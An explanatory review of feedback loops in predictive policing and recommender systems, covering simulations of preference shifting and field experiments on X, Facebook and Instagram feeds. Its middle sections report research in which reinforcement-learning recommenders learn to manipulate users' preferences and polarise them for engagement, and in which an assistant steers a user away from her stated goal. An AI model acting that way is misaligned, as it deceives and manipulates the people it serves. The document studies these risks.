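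Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens however small the difference between the districts. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second, though this can take an extremely long time. If each district starts with 10 records, average growth alone would give the second district 90% of patrols only after officers had recorded about 35 billion crimes in the first. Over any realistic period, the luck of the first few visits would matter more. If the crime rates are equal and each district starts with one record, luck alone determines the long-run division of patrols, and every division is equally likely.

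Larger differences between districts and faster removal of old records speed the process up. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and removed old records at a rate of 1% a day. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and the second had 379. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%. A third district, which they picked at random, had only 7 recorded incidents, although its estimated drug use was nearly two-thirds of the top district's.

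Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers are. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, district B in the worked example ends up with 73% of patrols. That is much better than 100% but still above the correct 67%.

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the officers' discoveries before they reach the software. If 90% of patrols go to a district, the police discard 90% of the discoveries from that district and 10% of those from the other one. Extra visits then no longer produce extra records. In the worked example, B's share after each of the four rounds becomes 59%, 61%, 63% and 64%, and it approaches 67% without passing it. The police can do this without access to the software's internal workings. When Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol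 itself, its forecasts varied wildly between runs. With the correction, the forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right value.

The correction assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime there at its true rate. If officers stop and search people more readily in one neighbourhood, they will record more crime per visit, and the corrected software will reproduce that distortion. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that there is considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work when it does. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime, a heavily patrolled district would gradually produce fewer records, and the software would then send fewer patrols there.

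### Popular items and varied tastes

Recommenders have a similar gap in their data, since people rarely click on things they haven't seen. A song that gets a few early plays becomes easier to recommend, and recommendations bring it more plays. An equally good song with no early plays gives the model nothing to learn from. Over many rounds, this can concentrate attention on a small part of the catalogue.

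A recommender can increase the variety each person hears while reducing the variety across the group. Suppose four listeners each play only one artist, all different, and a recommender then persuades them to divide their time between the same two artists. Individual diversity rises because each listener now hears two artists instead of one, but collective diversity falls because the group as a whole hears two instead of four. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

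Experiments on real services have produced conflicting results on whether recommendations make each person's choices more varied. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) cite retail research in which recommendations broadened what each person bought while concentrating total demand, and Spotify studies in which recommendations made listening less varied. They therefore built a simulation to test whether the conflict came from how researchers measure diversity.

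Barlacchi and colleagues started with real purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two further years of choices, retraining the recommenders every month. The adoption rate was the chance that a simulated person would pick from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the person chose unaided from a mixture of bestsellers, past choices and unfamiliar items. The researchers tried adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

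They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all of it. For each individual, they calculated it only over items the person had already chosen. Someone who plays five old favourites more evenly therefore counts as more diverse without having heard anything new.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates were individually consuming a clearly more diverse range of items. On Amazon, this effect was small and differed between recommenders. Collective diversity on Amazon fell as adoption rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee, the bestseller, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets lost 86% of their sales. On Last.fm, collective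 diversity changed little.

SpectralCF is an extreme case that a shop would have little reason to choose. In the accuracy test before the Amazon simulation, it recommended less than 2% of the items, whereas the most accurate recommender covered 71%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a person's earlier choices, directed more demand towards niche products. How much a loop concentrates demand therefore depends heavily on the recommender's design, even when the customers and the catalogue are the same.

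When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation month by month, individual diversity fell steadily with every recommender and at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from comparing adoption rates at a single moment, and that the feedback loop erodes it over time. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful because the adoption rates included zero, so the simulated customers narrowed their choices even when they never followed a recommendation. This is probably because bestsellers and a person's own past choices made up 80% of the options in the simulation's model of unaided choice. Collective concentration on Amazon is stronger evidence that recommendations have an effect, because it increased with adoption. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases also more than doubled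 between zero and full adoption.

### When loops dampen

A feedback loop can make a prediction less likely to come true or more likely, depending on how people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, and the prediction proves wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction.

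A loop can also correct an error in the data. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the recommender at first underestimated one group's interest in an item. As it recorded more of that group's clicks, its estimates improved, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. A reinforcing loop does not necessarily grow forever, because there is often a limit. For example, nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day. A loop that counteracts a change can overcorrect, as in the example with feedback of −1, where the predictions never settled.

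Fresh data from outside the loop also has a steadying effect. Many researchers fear that language models will deteriorate as companies train them on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt calculates that if each new model trains on 10% human text and 90% text from its predecessor, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth every round, leaving about 35% after ten rounds. If engineers keep all the old machine-written text in the training data, the gap closes far more slowly, and roughly half of it could remain after a thousand rounds. These figures assume unlimited data in every round. With limited samples, rare expressions can disappear from the machine-written text before the human text restores them.

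Almost all of this evidence comes from theory and simulation. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on real credit records but used a formula to generate the applicants' reactions to the model. Ensign and colleagues used real incident records but simulated the patrols. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), Dean, Dong and colleagues found that research on recommender loops mostly tries to anticipate or control their effects, and that there is room for much more work on monitoring them in practice.

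Real experiments are difficult because a firm that deploys one model cannot see how another would have affected the same people. The effects can also be slow to appear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a bank whose rejected applicants may take years to change their finances before they apply again.

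## How recommenders can change what users want

When a platform's click rate rises, its recommender may have improved, or its users may have changed. Suppose 100 people use a platform that shows everyone football posts. Fifty are fans who click on 60% of them, and the other fifty click on 20%, so the overall rate is 40%. That rate could reach 60% in three ways.

| What happens | Who uses the platform afterwards | Click rate |
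|---|---|---|
| Learning: the recommender discovers that the other fifty like cooking and shows them that instead | All 100, with the same interests as before | 60% |
| Selection: the other fifty get bored and leave | The 50 fans | 60% |
| Preference shift: the other fifty come to like football as much as the fans do | All 100, half of them with new interests | 60% |

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed them. A recommender's click rate can rise because of a preference shift, because the system got better at finding what users already wanted, or because users who rarely clicked left. Full logs would help to separate these cases, because they record who left and which topics people clicked on. A company that judges its recommender by the click rate alone would count all three as the same success.

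### Why a long horizon can favour influence

Changing what a user wants often reduces clicks at first and increases them later, so it matters how far ahead a recommender's training counts rewards. This distance is called the horizon. A recommender with the shortest horizon picks whatever is most likely to get a click now. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, allows longer horizons.

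In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer if he saw one. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100. If ordinary videos are worth 0, turning Bob into a believer loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 800 over ten. A recommender can learn this manipulation without anyone programming it, because if training happens to try showing Bob a series of conspiracy videos, the higher total reinforces that choice.

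Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change increases total reward over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at first.

Optimizing a recommender over a long horizon can also protect users. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but later makes people trust the feed less, and the objective includes that loss only if the horizon is long enough. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

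### Three experiments with simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether such an incentive can affect a recommender that nobody designed to plan ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour, and it includes both selection and preference shifts.

In their toy news service, simulated users arrive one at a time. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts it at the top. The user's interest in that type then rises. Users also become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. The researchers ran the service with and without population-based training, a method of tuning models. In this experiment, the method ran 20 copies of the network and, every 10 steps, replaced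 the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate.

With this tuning, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. The extra change appeared only in networks that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The likely reason is that copies whose earlier choices had made their users easier to predict scored better and survived. Krueger and colleagues built the drift in interests into the simulation, so the result is not evidence about whether real readers' interests drift. But it shows that changing the training procedure can increase drift even when the stated goal, accurate prediction, stays the same.

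The same problem appeared in a simple game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the current round should never cooperate. But Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs, even with its horizon set to one round. Setting a short horizon therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Moving programs between copies of the game, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier moves, largely solved the problem there but did not work well in the news service.

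*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that plan ahead, because platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. It defines "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating users' opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement. By its test, a recommender tampers if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

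In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A "strong left" user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists do not react. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

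Tampering can increase total clicks. Suppose, for example, that each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing articles by a tenth (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. With only five articles, starting with a right-wing one would lower the expected clicks from 2 to 1.86.

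Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning on five kinds of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although they got few clicks. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked.

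A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the source with the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that tampering was not necessary for high rewards, yet repeated training kept producing it. However, about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side and so polarised users too, which makes the comparison less clear.

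A company doesn't know the rules its users follow, so it would have to estimate how a new recommender would shift their preferences before launching it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers each user's preferences and simulates how they would change under the new recommender. The company then compares the simulated shift with shifts it considers safe. The researchers use two such shifts as baselines, no change at all and the "natural" change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random.

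They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever tastes the recommender makes convenient. Users with certain tastes were more predictable, so moving users towards those tastes raised engagement. The table shows the value of the items users chose, measured by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | User's preferences at the time | User's initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
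|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but what its users chose had about zero value by their initial preferences. The penalty, which gave the last two columns the same weight in training as engagement, prevented most of the shift in preferences but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

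These figures come from training and evaluation with the users' true rules. When the researchers used their learned model instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the model underestimated the shift in preferences. Judged by users' initial preferences, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's results scored 1.28 under the learned model and −0.08 under the true rules. The researchers also chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and say that not all real settings will do so.

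### Drift without planning

The short-horizon recommender in the table also changed its users' preferences, though less. A recommender can do this without planning if people come to like what they see. Suppose a user is interested in only two topics, football and cooking, and clicks on 52% of football posts and 48% of cooking posts. Each post the user sees raises their interest in its topic by 5% of the gap between that interest and 100%, and lowers their interest in the other topic by the same amount. The recommender always shows the topic that is more likely to get a click. A second user starts with the figures reversed.

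| Posts shown | First user's interest in football | Second user's interest in football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 96% | 4% |

The two users started out almost identical and ended up with opposite tastes. Every recommendation was the best choice at the time. Each user's click rate rose from 52% to 96%, so the company would see only a recommender that kept improving. If the feed had alternated between the topics, the first user's interest in football would have stayed between 49% and 54%.

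This simplifies a rule from *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), which analyses a recommender that treats users' preferences as fixed when they actually shift slightly towards everything it recommends. The more the recommender repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarise users.

Better predictions can make the drift faster. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated five recommenders with users whose interest in an item moved one way after a click and the other way if they ignored it. Four of the five quickly narrowed the user's strongest interests to the same few items. The two with exact knowledge of the user did so faster than the two that learned from clicks. The fifth chose items at random, and even its users drifted, though slowly. The researchers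 suggest constantly adding new items and limiting how often a user sees each one.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people whose preferences shift towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A recommender can then get high ratings by repeatedly recommending one item that a user likes slightly. If liking runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0.1, the paper's formula with a step size of 0.1 gives 0.74 after 25 repetitions and more than 0.99 after 50. Because maximising ratings is so easy in this model, Dean and Morgenstern looked for ways to recommend things people like while leaving their preferences almost unchanged. They prove that this is possible if the available items are varied enough.

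### Users who limit what they consume

So far the simulated users have accepted whatever the feed did to them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who notice the influence and sometimes refuse to click. Opinions run from −1, fully against some proposal, to +1, fully in favour. With the values from their main example, the rules are

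after a click: new opinion = 0.25 × original + 0.20 × current + 0.55 × recommended

after no click: new opinion = 0.56 × original + 0.44 × current

If someone's opinion starts at −1 and they click on every article in favour, it moves to 0.10, 0.32 and 0.36 in the first three steps and eventually settles at 0.375. If they then stop clicking, it falls to −0.39, −0.73 and −0.88 in the next three steps and continues towards −1.

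Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare three clicking habits. The opinions of people who always click drift the furthest. People who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion but lose the benefit of the content. People in the third group click less only when their opinion has moved more than a set distance from where it began. In the main example, which gives equal weight to enjoying content and avoiding drift, this third habit served users best. The platform earned most from people who always clicked.

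The model shows that influence doesn't have to accumulate, but users in the model can easily resist it. They know their original opinion and how far they have moved from it, and they return to it as soon as they stop clicking. In the two-topic example, interest doesn't return to its starting level by itself, and no single post moves it by more than 2.4 percentage points, a change few people would notice.

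### What would count as evidence in real users

In all of these models, the researchers had to supply a rule for how preferences change, and their rules conflict. In Krueger and colleagues' model of a news service, left-wing readers who see right-wing articles become more interested in them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, they become more interested in left-wing articles. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which would work against the drift in their own model. A strategy that exploits one of these rules could fail or backfire with users whose preferences follow another.

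The simulations are good evidence that training can produce a recommender that shifts users' preferences if there is a profitable way to do so. They don't show whether such a way exists with real users, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

A lasting change in users' behaviour does not by itself show that what they want has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, but the evidence suggested that this was because the recommender had learned from users' clicks during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, rather than because their tastes had changed.

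A more convincing experiment would randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months, then give everyone the same unranked posts to choose from, preferably outside the platform. If the groups still chose differently weeks later, the difference would be in the users, not their feeds. Proving tampering would be harder still, since the company would have to show that its recommender made certain choices because they changed users, for instance by comparing it with a version whose training did not reward such changes.

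### When the user endorses the change

Even if an experiment found a preference shift, someone would still have to judge whether it was unwanted, and the user may be happy with it. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and calming her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

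Judging the assistant by Alice's original wishes, which seems the obvious remedy, could trap people in preferences they would otherwise outgrow. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos and will steer him back to conspiracy theories if he changes his mind. Original wishes can also be mistaken. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one, so a system that served his original ambition would make him permanently unhappy.

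Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing. They also point out that the numbers alone cannot show whether the influence is acceptable, because Bob's −100 followed by a series of +100s could equally describe a child who hates the first violin lesson and loves all the later ones.

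*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline. This avoids judging each change, but it would restrict good influences as well as bad, and someone still has to choose the baseline. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed in 2022, which is easy to simulate, but hardly anyone's tastes develop under one.

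Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, looks for the standard in users' own reflection on which desires they want to have. Someone may watch short videos every night and wish they had no appetite for them. Clicks reveal only the appetite, so a recommender that learns from them can feed it against the user's wish. Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are.

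This standard works well for people who regret how their feed has changed them. It is less useful for Alice, who has no regrets, because the assistant may have changed her considered views along with her appetite. Asking her beforehand which changes she would welcome avoids that problem, but it gives her earlier self a veto over every later change of mind.

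## What experiments on live feeds have found

Simulations show that a recommender could change its users. To find out whether real recommenders do, researchers have to give similar people different feeds and then compare those people. Since 2020, several teams have done this with users of Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit for between a week and six months, then surveyed them about politics. Survey answers are narrower evidence than a direct test of what people want, but they show whether a feed can change opinions.

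Many of these surveys use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). It measures affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other side, which can grow even if nobody's views on policy change. Researchers usually report other effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

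### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", the ranked feed, and "Following", the chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds in an experiment run without X's involvement. The polling firm YouGov recruited American panel members who used X at least several times a month, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to a feed. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and completing a second survey, on average seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

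About a quarter of the participants (1,206 people) had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Random assignment therefore showed the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and switching it off for the second.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of participants' answers on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.21. Participants gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and moved towards Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. They also used X more. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected participants' party loyalties or affective polarisation.

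The raw percentages for three of the outcomes show the pattern.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

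After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, but the answers of people who switched it off did not move back. Statistical noise is unlikely to explain this difference, because the switching-off experiment had three times as many participants. Its p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal of 0.12 would almost certainly have shown up.

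Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

### What people saw and whom they followed

Some participants earned extra money by running a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Comparing the two sets of posts shows what the algorithm changed.

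| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative content grew faster than liberal content, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, probably because the sample leaned Democratic. The share of posts from activists was also higher in the algorithmic feed, by about 3 percentage points for each side.

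Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off did not change how likely people were to follow any of these accounts, since people don't unfollow an account just because they have changed the order of their feed.

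The new accounts also altered the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked what participants would see there, whichever feed they had been using. Conservative accounts made up about 24% of the posts for people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with about 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If those who had switched it on had then switched it off, they would still have seen much of what it had introduced. The estimated 9-point difference comes from a small group and could be as low as 3 points or as high as 15.

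Other evidence suggests that following an account can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which researchers gave young adults incentives to follow political video makers. Following progressive-minded creators moved participants' policy attitudes to the left, so the direction of the change seems to depend on which accounts people follow.

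Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention. In America in 2023 that happened to be more conservative content, but he thinks the same design could favour other politics elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether this or a deliberate preference by X's owner explains the result, because it compared the feeds without examining why they differed.

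The main weakness of the on-off comparison is that the two groups had chosen their original feeds. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups match on such characteristics, and the results held, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits. For instance, someone who turns off an algorithm may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when it comes back on.

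No participant switched the algorithm on and later off, so the persistence of its effect is inferred from two different groups of people. Many of those on the chronological feed had probably used the default algorithmic feed before, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm more than that of first encountering it.

Compliance is a smaller problem. Most of the evidence that people kept to their assigned feed is self-reported, with 85% saying they did so always or most of the time. The extension confirmed it for 89% of the people who ran it, and lapses would normally make an effect look smaller. The results apply to active users of one platform in one summer, more than six months after Elon Musk bought it. The neural network that now selects posts on X could favour different content.

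### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

Before this experiment, the best-known test of feed algorithms had found no political effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran that test with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, and reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. One hypothesis was that this would reduce polarisation over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

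Guess and colleagues found that users given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no change in users' polarisation or political attitudes. Some of the changes in content may have offset one another, since less uncivil language and more untrustworthy content could plausibly push opinions in opposite directions.

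*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment that changed only one feature of the feed, cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Users saw more content from the other side and less incivility, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

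Meta funded the research, and several of its employees were co-authors. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the work showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs", according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. The journal *Science* presented the findings less favourably to the company. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta asked the journal to add a question mark to imply that the matter was unsettled, but *Science* considered its presentation fair.

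In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's ranking while the experiment was running. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the 2023 paper did not report. The control group, which kept the ordinary ranked feed, therefore saw a version with unusually strong measures against misinformation for part of the study. In a separate set of Facebook data covering more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

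This matters most for the finding on untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported that its share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced it by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have been only about 22% lower (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). That figure is rough because the changes covered only part of the experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of the drop.

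Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their work does not overturn the null result. But for part of its run, the experiment behind that result compared a chronological feed with emergency ranking, so it is weaker evidence about the ranking Facebook ordinarily uses. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Bagchi and colleagues note that even when researchers register their plans before an experiment, platforms can change what is being studied without telling anyone.

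### Why switching off can show no effect

Even with a stable algorithm, the Meta experiment could not have supported Clegg's conclusion, because the feed could already have influenced both groups beforehand. Suppose a company tries to find out whether its language app teaches French by taking people who have used it for five years, telling half of them to delete it, and testing everyone three months later. Both halves speak French about equally well. This would not show that the app teaches nothing, because everyone had learned their French before the experiment began.

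Guess and colleagues also studied people who already used ranked feeds. If ranking had changed their opinions in earlier years, both groups would have started with the changed opinions, and a difference would have appeared only if those opinions faded within three months of switching ranking off. A chronological feed would still include posts from accounts people had followed on the algorithm's suggestion, and posts that other users were still writing for a ranked feed, and both would slow the fading.

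The X experiment is especially useful because it also tested switching the algorithm on, which avoids this problem. Its result for switching the algorithm off agrees with Meta's, so a researcher who had run only that half would have concluded that X's algorithm had no effect on political opinions.

Experiments in which people leave a platform also fit this explanation, since leaving removes both the ranking and the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

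These findings do not show that Facebook's ranking changed opinions before 2020, because a feed that had never influenced anyone would have produced the same null result. Facebook and X may also differ. The two studies agree on affective polarisation, which did not change in either direction on X.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in so many ways that comparing them can't identify which posts matter. Other researchers have therefore kept the platform's ranking and moved only certain posts. Like the researchers who rearranged Google's results, they can do this with a browser extension, without the company's permission.

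*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on live X feeds in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About a tenth of the posts that participants normally saw met this standard.

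The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days and then saw either altered or unaltered feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds and raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder, with a range of 0.17 to 4.79. Three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

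Each estimate only narrowly excludes zero. Together they are more convincing, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison indicates the size of the effects but not whether they would last, since the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended. In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness rose and fell with hostile posts, but the final survey showed no effect on emotions.

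In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of five ranking algorithms, three from a competition they held for better algorithms and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension applied one of the five to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of each participant outside the control group. Some algorithms promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that might appeal to both parties, and another added news from 95 credible sources. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

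Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Two algorithms had clear effects individually. One that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. The added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence.

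The average effect is very small, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes. If those were independent and the algorithms did nothing, there would be a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five algorithms are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect in that direction.

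The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms. Adopting one might also do little harm to the platform's business, since participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the added news.

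### Posts people engage with and posts they want

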